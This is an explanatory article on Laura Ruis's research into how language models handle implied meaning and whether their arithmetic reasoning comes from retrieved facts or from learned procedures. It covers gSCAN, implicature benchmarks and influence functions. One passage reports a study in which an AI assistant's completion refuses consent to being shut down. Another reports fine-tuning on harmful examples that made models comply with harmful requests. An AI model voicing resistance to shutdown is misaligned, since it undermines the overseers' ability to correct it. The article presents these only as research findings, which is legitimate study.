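# Laura Ruis's research on implied meaning and on how language models learn to reason

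## Laura Ruis's work and the question behind it

Laura Ruis is a machine learning researcher who studies large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Ruis did her doctorate at University College London (UCL) under Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, in the DARK Lab (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge). The lab works mainly on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, and is interested in agents that must handle natural language and outside knowledge. During her doctorate, she also worked part time at Cohere, which builds language models. By April 2026 she was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the byline of *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026).

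The bibliography ML Anthology lists nine papers by Ruis between 2020 and 2026, on subjects ranging from debates between language models to the prestige of occupations. Two of them belong together, although their subjects look unrelated. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models grasp what a speaker implies, and found that most of the models they tried did little better than guessing. The paper's earlier title was *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators*. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which documents in a model's training text had shaped its answers to simple mathematics questions.

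Both lines of research concern what a correct answer reveals about a model's ability. A model may answer correctly because it has the skill the question is meant to test, because it memorised the answer, or because it found a shortcut that happens to work on that test.

### An early attempt with a made-up world

Ruis had already worked on a version of this problem as a student at the University of Amsterdam. During an internship at Facebook AI Research, she studied systematic generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts, with Brenden Lake, Marco Baroni and others. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test called gSCAN, in which a network reads a command such as "walk to the red small circle" and has to produce the right moves on a small grid of objects. The researchers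 deliberately left some combinations out of the training examples. One particular circle appeared in training as "the circle" or "the large circle", and was called "the small circle" only in the test. Their baseline network carried out 98% of commands correctly when the test contained no new kind of combination, 35% in the small-circle test, and none when the target lay to the south-west, a direction missing from training.

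High scores on gSCAN later turned out to be hard to interpret. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained a general-purpose Transformer, the type of network that language models use, and it scored above 99% on five of eight test sets, including the small-circle test. But it needed a lot of training data for such a small language. On most of the tests, its scores dropped significantly when it was trained on less than about 40% of the 360,000 examples. Wu, Kreiss and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *ReaSCAN*. They showed that a model can succeed on gSCAN without working out how the parts of a command fit together, because many details of the commands and scenes don't affect the right answer.

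Failures were ambiguous too, because a single score for right and wrong answers doesn't show which part of the task a network got wrong. Qiu and colleagues looked at commands that joined "pull" with "while spinning", a pairing absent from training. The network got only 22% of the action sequences right, yet its agent finished on the correct square 88% of the time. It could usually find the object but lacked a way to combine a known verb with a known manner.

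### How developers train a model and how users prompt it

Ruis and her colleagues generated every training example in gSCAN themselves, so they could decide what to leave out. Controlling what is left out is impractical with a large language model, because developers train it on vast amounts of text that they didn't write.

Training begins with pretraining. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. When it predicts badly, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token more probable. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Most developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means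 training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. In their study of implied meaning, Ruis and colleagues compared base models with models fine-tuned in several different ways.

A user can also steer a finished model through the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction, and a few-shot prompt adds solved examples. In one of the test items on implied meaning, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?", Juan responds "I have to work", and the model has to decide whether this means yes or no. The few-shot version first shows other exchanges with their meanings filled in, such as one where someone asks "Are you having fun?" and the reply "Is the pope Catholic?" is marked as yes. The team tried prompts with between one and thirty examples. The examples do not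 change the model's parameters, and they have no effect once they are removed from the prompt.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. One prompt in the tracing study asks for the value of (7 - 4) * 7 and tells the model to think step by step. The smaller of the two models that Ruis and colleagues studied, which has 7 billion parameters, first calculates 7 - 4 = 3, then 3 * 7 = 21, and answers 21. These steps can help the model as well as the reader. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so the 3 is there when it gets to the multiplication.

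Xu and colleagues showed how much this can matter by giving several models a path-finding puzzle. Branches of equal length spread out from a centre, and the model has to name the first step towards a given end point. When the models had to answer without writing out any steps, GPT-4o could learn the task only from puzzles at most five steps deep. GPT-5.4, which the team could prompt with examples but not fine-tune, managed seven. Models that learned to write out their search solved puzzles twenty steps deep, the deepest the team tried, after only 20 training updates. The leading models now routinely produce long chains of thought.

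### Why held-out tests stopped being enough

Machine learning researchers normally check whether a model has learned a skill or just memorised examples by training it on one part of their data and testing it on the other. A model that has only memorised its training examples does badly on the test. gSCAN was a strict version of this method because its test commands differed from the training commands in ways the researchers had planned.

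The method only works if the test stays out of the training data. That is hard because pretraining text now runs to trillions of tokens, much of it from the web, where the questions and answers of popular benchmarks (standard test sets) also circulate. Researchers call it contamination when test material ends up in the training text. Ruis and colleagues cite a series of earlier studies that found a high percentage of contaminated data in many widely used benchmarks. Filtering only partly solves the problem. Filters typically search for runs of words that the test and the training text share, so they can miss a reworded question, and one of those earlier studies found that reworded test questions can still affect a model's score.

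Contamination does not prove that a model memorised anything, either. If the answer to a test question appears in the pretraining text, the model could have recalled it, but may still have worked it out afresh. Contamination is almost unavoidable for simple arithmetic, because nobody could pretrain a model on ordinary text and keep out every statement that 7 - 4 is 3 or that 3 * 7 is 21.

### Retrieval or a learned procedure

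There are two rival accounts of how a model gets from (7 - 4) * 7 to 21.

According to the first explanation, the model retrieves facts it memorised during pretraining. It recalls that 7 - 4 is 3 and that 3 * 7 is 21, then combines them. It would recall these facts in the same way it recalls that Mount Everest is the tallest mountain. A tidy chain of thought is not evidence against this explanation, because the model could have recalled each line separately. This strategy could fail on less familiar numbers, because the model may have no stored fact to recall.

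The other account is that the model applies a procedure. It has learned the steps for problems of this form (first the bracket, then the multiplication) and can apply them to whatever numbers the question contains. It could have learned them from formulae, code, or worked examples with other numbers. Such a model should be about as likely to solve (8 - 3) * 6 whether or not that problem appeared in its training text.

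A model might combine the two, applying a learned order of steps but recalling 3 * 7 = 21 as a single fact, as most adults do. Ruis and colleagues therefore treat retrieving facts and applying a general procedure as ends of a spectrum, and they describe how training documents should contribute to answers at each end. If the model only retrieves, a few specific documents that contain the needed facts should contribute heavily to an answer, and most others very little. If it applies a general procedure, many documents should contribute a little each, and the same documents should help with many different questions of the same type.

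Earlier evidence was mixed. Language models solve a wide range of problems, but they also make mistakes that people would not make, and several studies found that they do better on the kinds of problems that are common in their training text. That last result fits retrieval well, but it would also be expected if models learn a procedure badly when they see too few examples of it. In a post about the tracing study on her website, Ruis objects that most studies that concluded in favour of retrieval never looked at the pretraining data. She began the project believing that the models might be relying on answers they had already seen, and she writes that she was surprised when the result pointed towards procedures.

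She has continued to work on the idea. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), on which Ruis is the last author, defines procedural knowledge as reusable behaviours and examines whether a model can learn one from only a description in its training data, such as a program's source code. Models can learn this way, but they carry out the instructions less reliably than when they are in the prompt.

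### Likelihood and nats

Both studies rely on the probabilities that a model gives to pieces of text. At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The likelihood of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. Suppose that an answer consists of four tokens and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The likelihood of the answer is then

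0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.03125 = 1/32.

For longer texts these products become extremely small, so researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 1/32 is about -3.47. Dropping the minus sign gives the answer's information content, about 3.47 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Each token of probability 0.5 contributes about 0.69 nats, and the token of probability 0.25 contributes about 1.39. Text carries many nats if the model gives it a low probability, and none if the model gives it a probability of 1. Longer answers tend to carry more nats because they have more tokens.

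The study of implied meaning compares how likely a model finds two versions of the same sentence, one ending in "which means no" and the other in "which means yes". The versions differ only in the last word, so only that word can make one likelier than the other. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.03 and "yes" a probability of 0.02 after Juan's remark about work, it passes, even if it gives some other word a much higher probability. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that this is more lenient than requiring the model to write "no" itself, but argue that "no" is not the only sensible way to continue the sentence.

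The tracing study uses changes in log-likelihood. A training document that raises an answer's log-likelihood by 1 multiplies the answer's likelihood by about 2.72, which would take the four-token answer above from roughly 3% to 8.5%. Ruis and colleagues divide such changes by the number of nats in the answer to compare short answers with long ones. Here that gives 1/3.47, or about 0.29 per nat.

The two studies use different methods to examine what a correct answer reveals. The first tests how models respond when an answer is only implied. Juan's "I have to work" contains neither a yes nor a no, so a model has to go beyond the literal words to choose correctly. The team could compare models with different training against one another and against people. The second study starts with answers that models have already given to types of problem they mostly get right. The team used a statistical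 technique called influence functions to estimate how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had made those answers more or less likely.

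## Can language models work out implied meaning?

Suppose Esther invites Juan to a party and he answers, "I have to work." He has turned her down without saying no. This is an implicature, a meaning that a speaker conveys and that differs from the literal meaning of the words. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the first influential account of implicature in 1975. He proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate by saying enough, telling the truth, keeping to the point and being clear. Juan's remark looks like a change of subject, but Esther assumes that he is still answering her, so she looks for a meaning that would make it relevant. People who are working can't be at a party, so she concludes that he means no.

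Grice distinguished two kinds of conversational implicature. A generalised implicature comes with certain words and needs little or no context. If Esther asks "You know all these people?" and Juan says "Some", she infers that he doesn't know all of them, because if he did, he could easily have said so. A particularised implicature depends on the situation. Juan's "I've gotta get up early" means no in reply to "Want to stay for a nightcap?", but it would mean yes in reply to "Shall I set an alarm for you?" Speakers can cancel either kind without contradicting themselves. Juan could add that he actually knows everyone, or that he would like a nightcap anyway.

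A model can write fluent English and still miss what someone is implying. *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, "Have you seen my phone?" The model replied that it had, whereas most people would realise that the user wanted help finding the phone.

### How the test works

The test dialogues come from a collection that Elizabeth Jasmi George and Radhika Mamidi published in 2020. Each has a question, an indirect reply and a label giving the implied answer, yes or no. Ruis and colleagues set aside 600 dialogues for testing and drew the solved examples for few-shot prompts from a separate set. They sorted some of the 600 by hand and found 47 generalised and 94 particularised implicatures, along with smaller groups that depend on idioms, rhetorical questions or physical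 facts. Most of the rest didn't fit clearly into any category.

For most models, the procedure was as follows:

1. Put the dialogue into a template, such as a sentence that reports Esther's question about the nightcap and Juan's reply about getting up early, and stops after "which means".
2. Complete the sentence twice, once with "yes" and once with "no".
3. Calculate the likelihood that the model gives to each version.
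4. Count a pass if the coherent version, here the one ending in "no", is the likelier.

The team repeated this with six templates, because small changes in wording can affect a model's answers. Three were ordinary sentences like the one above, and three put the question, the response and the meaning on separate lines. A model's score is its average over the six templates, and guessing would give 50%.

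This ranking is more lenient than scoring the word a model writes, which may be neither "yes" nor "no". The team had to score the written word for ChatGPT and GPT-4, however, because OpenAI's interface for them did not return the probabilities that the ranking needs. To make this fairer, the team instructed both models to output only "yes" or "no", even if uncertain. Their scores are still not strictly comparable with those of the other models, but the difference in method is unlikely to have raised them.

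Twenty native English speakers also took the test and averaged 86.2%. Each person judged one of four sets of 150 dialogues, and five people judged each set. The paper gives two figures for the best human performance. The highest individual score was 92%, and the average of the top scores from the four sets was 89.8%.

Some of the human answers were marked wrong only because the labels were wrong. In 30 of the 600 dialogues, at most one of the five people agreed with the label, and the team judged that 18 of these labels were wrong. In one, the question is "Are you busy?", the reply is "I'm drowning in work", and the label is no. Someone who understood every dialogue would therefore score about 97%.

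BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a task built from the same dialogues. The task's contributors removed the dialogues they considered ambiguous and kept 492. One of the removed dialogues has the question "Can you lend me hundred dollars?" and the reply "Is this supposed to be some kind of a joke?" The people in Ruis's study scored 92.8% on the dialogues that appear in both tests and 71.9% on the 189 that BIG-bench leaves out. Ruis and colleagues object that every implicature is ambiguous to some degree, so a test without ambiguous cases overestimates how well models handle real conversation.

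### What the models scored

Ruis and colleagues grouped the models by the training they had received after pretraining. These are some of their zero-shot results, which now belong to the history of the subject:

| Training after pretraining | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | GPT-3 | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue | BlenderBot | 53.4% |
| Instruction tuning, one instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 | 60.8% |
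| Instruction tuning, one instruction per example | text-davinci-001 | 72.3% |
| Instruction tuning, one instruction per example | GPT-4 | 81.8% |
| Human average | | 86.2% |

BlenderBot did worst of these, although its developers had trained it specifically on conversations. Size did not help much either. The GPT-3 score in the table is for a version with 1.3 billion parameters, and the version with 175 billion scored 57.2%.

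Accuracy differed greatly between Grice's two kinds of implicature, which the averages don't show. The team found that text-davinci-001, a version of InstructGPT, got 79.3% of the generalised implicatures (like the "Some" example) right, but only 59.7% of the particularised ones (like the nightcap example). People got 83.2% of the particularised ones right.

A separate check suggests that the better models were not just exploiting a pattern in the questions. When the team showed GPT-4 only the question, it scored 48.9%, about what guessing would give. With only the reply, it scored 62.6%. The higher score does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 was exploiting a pattern in the replies, because some replies, such as "Do fish swim?", imply an answer whatever the question was.

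GPT-4 reached 86.5%, the human level, when the prompt included five examples with a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. In one dialogue, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it." The implied answer is yes, because a bus has to exist before it can be unreliable. GPT-4 got this wrong when the five examples contained only answers. With a chain of thought, it first wrote that there must be a bus but that it may not be dependable, and then answered yes. Writing out the steps let it separate the reply's negative tone from the question of whether there was a bus.

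Most of the improvement was on particularised implicatures. GPT-4 got 72.0% of them right with thirty plain examples and 81.6% with five that included reasoning. On generalised implicatures, its score rose only from 86.2% to 88.7%.

GPT-4's prompt also described the person replying as a cooperative conversational partner, and its worked examples repeatedly included the reasoning that the reply must therefore be relevant. This is Grice's own account of how listeners work out an implicature. The people in the study received no such hint, so the match between 86.5% and 86.2% doesn't show that GPT-4 without the hint was as good as people. The prompt didn't help every model. The accuracy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters fell from 68.7% with five plain examples to 60.3% when the examples included reasoning.

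### From a verdict on all models to a claim about fine-tuning

The original title, *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators*, was a fair summary of the results in 2022. The best zero-shot score was 72%, about 14 points below the human average. Ruis and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions did best, but said they couldn't explain why InstructGPT outperformed the others, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the model.

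The 2023 revision of the paper added GPT-4, ChatGPT and Cohere's instruction-tuned models. GPT-4 scored 81.8% zero-shot, so the old title no longer fitted. The new subtitle is "Fine-tuning strategy matters for implicature resolution by LLMs", and the paper argues that example-level instruction tuning is far better than the other kinds of training at teaching models to work out implied meaning.

The table above can't establish that, because the models in it differ in much more than their fine-tuning. OpenAI and Google built text-davinci-001 and Flan-T5 at different sizes and pretrained them on different text. The best evidence comes from Cohere's model with 52 billion parameters, which the team could test both before and after instruction tuning:

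| Solved examples in the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.5% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 63.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 65.1% | 75.4% |

Without examples in the prompt, instruction tuning improved performance by only 1.7 points, less than the base model's typical variation of 4 points between templates. The tuned model clearly outperformed the base model only when the prompt contained examples. Perhaps the tuning taught it to learn from examples without improving its grasp of implicature.

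Ruis and colleagues tested this by replacing the answers in the solved examples with a random yes or no. If the tuned model had been learning to interpret replies from those examples, this should have lowered its score. With five examples, its score fell only from 75.4% to 73.5%, within the normal variation, while the base model's fell from 65.1% to 60.5%. The team concluded that the tuned model could already work out the implicatures, and that the examples mainly showed it what form the answer should take.

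This is a good reply to the objection, but it leaves something unexplained. The ranking method compares only "yes" with "no", so a model should do almost as well without knowing that one of those words is expected. Perhaps both words were so unlikely without examples that their order was mostly noise.

The Cohere comparison also can't show which part of the extra training mattered, because neither Cohere nor OpenAI had published its full method. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, object that it is particularly unclear where reinforcement learning from human feedback was used. In this technique, people compare a model's responses, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This could plausibly improve a model's ability to infer what a speaker wants, whatever form the instructions took.

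Ruis and colleagues point out that the ability appeared in much smaller models in the example-level group than in the other groups. This fits their claim but has the same weakness as the table. The study has no controlled comparison, which would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same data, with an instruction for each example in one case and one for each dataset in the other.

Results on BIG-bench, which uses an easier selection of dialogues, provide some evidence that fine-tuning isn't essential. PaLM, a very large Google model that had only been pretrained, scored 64.4% without examples and 91.7% with two. The latter is close to the 92.8% that people scored on most of the same dialogues.

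### Newer base models

Yu and colleagues reran the original zero-shot test on base models from 2025. OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters and 75.5% with 32 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 69.5% with 4 billion and 63.8% with 0.6 billion. The larger OLMo-2 models did about as well without fine-tuning as text-davinci-001 had done with it.

These results rule out the strongest reading of the 2023 paper, that base models perform close to chance without the right kind of fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues attribute the results to better pretraining. Contamination could also have contributed, since the dialogues had been public for years before developers trained these models.

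The same team also tested models at different stages of training. The 22 models included several families with a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (training on instructions paired with good responses) and a version after direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of responses where one is marked as better). Each test item contained two replies to the same remark. For example, a colleague asked "Are you going to the gym?" on a Friday might say that they have been slacking off lately, or might ask "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain what each speaker intended and why someone might choose one reply over the other. GPT-4.1 then compared the explanations with a reference that people had checked.

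Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and models at the last stage of training generally scored 8 or more. When GPT-4.1 compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 directly, it chose the supervised version over the base model 73% of the time, and the final version over the supervised one 80% of the time. But for the largest OLMo-2, it chose the base model over the supervised version 57% of the time.

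Each family starts from a single base model, so this comparison is much better controlled than the one in 2023, and it supports the general idea that fine-tuning helps. But some of the improvement may reflect fine-tuned models' ability to write clearer explanations on any subject. The two tests also rank base models differently. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters wrote better explanations than OLMo-2 with 7 billion, but scored 67.3% on the yes/no test against OLMo-2's 71.7%. Yu and colleagues didn't compare example-level tuning with dataset-level tuning, so the specific claim in the 2023 paper is still open.

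### Where performance stands now

Leading models now do about as well as people on several standard kinds of implicature. They do worse when the dialogue comes from real conversation or when the meaning depends on fine details of the situation.

In 2023, Hu, Floyd and colleagues tested language models and people on seven phenomena, including irony and indirect requests, using material written by experts (*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*). The largest models were highly accurate and tended to make the same kinds of mistake as people. But there were only 20 to 40 items for each phenomenon, so small differences from human performance would have been hard to detect.

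For *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues collected 271 implicatures from several sources. GPT-5.4 Thinking matched people at inferring "not all" from "some" and at identifying implied causes in newspaper articles. But the models struggled to do better than chance on 50 implicatures from recorded telephone conversations. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that they play golf near home. This sample of telephone conversations is small, but the other 144 conversational implicatures in the set are two-line exchanges from existing tests, not spontaneous dialogue.

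A control experiment in the same study casts some doubt on these successes. The models often chose the right interpretation even without seeing the remark or its context, so they may have been choosing whichever interpretation was most plausible in general.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) places the same question in different situations and asks the model to choose among five interpretations. "Have you done your homework?" is an order to stop playing when a stern father says it to a daughter who is gaming. When a panicked student asks classmates, it suggests that the student hasn't finished. On 400 hard items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%, while people averaged 88%.

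That gap partly results from how Arai and Ren chose the items. They kept only those on which at least four of five people agreed, then favoured ones where models disagreed with the human answer. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set. Developers have also released stronger models since.

The errors are still informative, because many are the opposite of the one about the phone. In these cases, the model infers a meaning beyond the literal words, but one that the situation doesn't support. For example, when an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", people read it as an offer of help, but some models interpret it as an insult.

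All these scores assume that each item has one correct reading. Lombardi and Lenci, in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, argue that this overlooks how much people's interpretations vary. Ruis's test contains items that people interpret differently. In one, the first speaker says Cathy is unhappy with her new room-mate and asks "Did you ask her why?" The other replies that they tried to find out but "could not pin it down", which the test labels as a yes. Only two of the five people chose yes, but GPT-4 with a chain of thought did so under all six templates and was scored as correct.

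Chains of thought affect Grice's two kinds of implicature differently. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that let the user control how much they reason before answering, so the team could vary the amount of reasoning without changing the model. With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models interpreted "some" or "or" more literally. GPT-5 inferred "not all" from "some" about 21 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort, but DeepSeek-V4 showed the opposite effect.

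The team used dialogues from Ruis's study to test how well models understood indirect answers. Accuracy mostly held steady or improved. It rose by 26 points in one 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and by 6.5 points in Qwen3-8B, though the Qwen3-8B gain is statistically uncertain.

To find out where the literal reading came from, Kou and colleagues interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. After 128 tokens, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37 points more often than with no reasoning, but by 1,024 tokens it chose it 22 points less often. The model typically arrived at the everyday meaning first, then abandoned it as it reasoned further. The literal reading is logically sound, because "some" is still true if the answer is "all", but people usually use "some" to mean "not all".

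## How influence functions trace an answer to training documents

The most direct way to find out whether a document shaped an answer is to remove the document from the training data, retrain the model from scratch and compare the probability each model gives the answer. If the answer is less likely without the document, the document had supported it. To test 5 million documents this way, Ruis and her colleagues would have had to pretrain each model another 5 million times.

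Influence functions estimate the result without retraining the model. Frank Hampel introduced the technique in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017.

### Deriving the estimate

Suppose that one document counts for slightly more in training. The trained parameters shift a little in response. An influence function calculates how quickly they begin to shift, then assumes that they continue at that rate until the document counts as one extra copy. Removing a copy has the opposite estimated effect, so one calculation covers both cases. The formula is

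I_f(x) = -∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

- θ stands for the parameters of the trained model.
- x is a training document, and L(x, θ) is the model's loss on it, which is the document's log-likelihood with the sign reversed.
- ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient of that loss. It has one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased.
- f(θ) is the log-likelihood of the completion given the prompt, and ∇f(θ) is its gradient.
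- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around θ, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ means that the numbers in ∇f(θ) multiply the matching numbers to their right, and the products are added up.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. With the minus sign, ∇L gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the parameters, and ∇f converts that into a change in the completion's log-likelihood. A positive result means the document makes the completion more likely, and a negative result means it makes it less likely.

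A model with a single parameter shows how this works. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and its loss on each is ½(θ - x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ is 4. To estimate what a second 6 would do:

1. The gradient of the loss on 6 is θ - x = 4 - 6 = -2.
2. The loss has the same curvature for every number, so H = 1.
3. θ therefore starts to move at a rate of -(1 × -2) = 2 per unit of added weight.
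4. Each of the three numbers has a weight of 1/3, so the predicted shift is 2/3, or about 0.67.

The mean of 2, 4, 6 and 6 is 4.5, so the real shift is only 0.5. The prediction is too high because θ slows down as it approaches 6. With more data, the error almost disappears. If 3,000 numbers had a mean of 4, the formula would predict that an extra 6 shifts the mean by 2/3000, and the real shift would be 2/3001.

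To include f, suppose the "completion" is the number 5, which becomes more likely as θ approaches 5. If its log-likelihood is -½(θ - 5)² plus a constant, ∇f is 1. The formula then gives 2 for adding another 6, which would move θ towards 5, and -2 for adding another 2, which would move it away.

### The Hessian and EK-FAC

In this example H is 1, so it doesn't affect the result. In a neural network, it describes how firmly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. The same push moves the parameters 100 times as far in a direction with a curvature of 0.1 as in one with a curvature of 10. Without H, the formula only measures how well the gradients of the document and the completion match. TracIn, a simpler method from 2020, does essentially this when researchers have only the final version of a model.

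A full Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, when the curvature can be zero or negative in some directions and the Hessian may have no inverse.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, dealt with both problems by replacing H with a related matrix that has no negative curvature and adding a small constant, known as damping, so that the matrix always has an inverse. This slightly changes what the score measures. It now estimates the effect of giving a document more weight while a penalty keeps the model's parameters and predictions close to their current values, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch.

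To make the calculation feasible, they used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer of the network as independent, so that each has its own, much smaller matrix. It approximates that matrix using two smaller ones, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. These two matrices determine a set of directions, and EK-FAC measures the curvature along each from data. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact matrix would have a trillion entries, whereas EK-FAC stores about 3 million.

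Until then, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023). Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion. They tested EK-FAC on a model with 810 million parameters by comparing its scores with the effects of training under the penalty. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, an older and much slower method, and more accurate than matching gradients. They did not test how closely training under the penalty resembles ordinary training.

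Their results suggested that larger models generalise more abstractly. In one completion, an AI assistant said it did not consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared words with this completion, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Surprisingly, however, a passage had almost no influence unless the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion.

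### The models, documents and questions

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to study two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, which had the same pretraining data. Even with EK-FAC, ranking the whole corpus for one question would cost about as much as pretraining. The team therefore drew six examples from each batch of pretraining data, which gave 5 million documents of 512 tokens, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They calculated each document's gradient once and compared it with compressed gradients for all the queries, which had to fit in memory together. That limited the number of queries to about 100 per model:

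| Type of query | Example | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | (7 - 4) * 7 | 20 | none |
| Slope of a line | The line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) | 20 | 20 |
| Linear equation | Solve 5x + 21 = 91 for x | none | 20 |
| Factual | What is the tallest mountain in the world? | 40 | 40 |
| Control | The slope is -22. What is the slope? | 20 | 20 |

The team used a type of mathematical problem only if the model correctly answered at least 80% of a larger set of 100 questions of that type. To reach this level, they had to keep the problems simple. The arithmetic used numbers from 0 to 20 and had positive answers, and no problem had a fraction as its answer. The model got half of the factual queries right and half wrong. Half of the control queries resembled the reasoning queries and half resembled the factual ones, but every control prompt contained the answer. For example, one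 prompt names the tallest mountain on the planet Zog and then asks for it.

The influence scores cover everything the model wrote, including its chain of thought and any mistakes. For the slope in the table, the 7B model correctly found a ratio of 19/-19. It then unnecessarily multiplied this by -1 and got the sign wrong. The two mistakes cancelled out, so it gave the correct answer of -1. The influential documents for this query are those that made this whole text more likely, so they don't necessarily teach the right method.

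Because the scores are per nat, the same change in log-likelihood produces a smaller score for a longer completion. A document that raises the log-likelihood by 0.1 scores 0.02 for a 5-nat factual answer but only 0.005 for a 20-nat chain of thought.

### Checking the scores by retraining

Influence functions estimate changes in likelihood, but Ruis and colleagues also wanted to know which documents help a model to answer correctly. They tested this on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions that can require counting or subtraction. They fine-tuned an earlier 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 8,000 examples and scored each example's influence on 50 test questions. Then they removed the most influential examples, fine-tuned the original model again five times and averaged its accuracy on the same 50 questions:

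| Examples removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by TracIn | Chosen by influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1,500 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Influence functions clearly found examples that mattered more than random ones. Their advantage over TracIn is less certain. It was 5 points at 2,000 examples, about as large as the variation between training runs, and TracIn did slightly better at 1,000. Results were similar on RACE, a multiple-choice test, where accuracy after removing 2,500 examples was 0.81 when they were chosen at random, 0.79 when chosen by TracIn and 0.74 when chosen by influence functions. The advantage was clearer when the team measured how well a small GPT-2 model predicted Wikipedia text, which is closer to what the formula estimates.

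All of these checks used fine-tuning data. The team removed up to a quarter of a small dataset that closely resembled the test questions, whereas a pretraining document is a tiny part of a huge and varied corpus. Ruis and colleagues say that repeating the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model would be extremely expensive, even on a subset of the pretraining data.

### What the method leaves out

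The scores cover only the parameters of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The calculation holds the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, fixed. This could matter because earlier research found that attention heads perform some forms of reasoning.

The method also ignores the fine-tuning data. The completions came from fine-tuned models, because base models are worse at following instructions, but the document gradients and curvature came from the base models. The scores therefore can't show whether worked solutions in the fine-tuning data taught a model to set out its steps. Ruis and colleagues defend leaving out this data by citing evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has.

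Using only a sample of documents is probably the most serious limitation, because the sample may not include the most influential documents for a query. Compressing the gradients and simplifying EK-FAC further seems to matter less. On a model with 124 million parameters, the resulting scores correlated at 0.93 with those from the fuller calculation.

### How far to trust the scores

Some researchers doubt that influence functions work on large language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. The harmful examples clearly made the models comply with harmful requests, because harmless ones alone had almost no effect. Yet when 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, the best influence method identified them with only 7.3% accuracy on Llama 2. A simple comparison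 of the model's internal representations reached 97.7%.

However, the study did not test EK-FAC, and the influence methods it did test did well on the task most like Ruis's. They matched arithmetic problems to training examples of the same type with 94% to 99% accuracy, though simple gradient matching did about as well.

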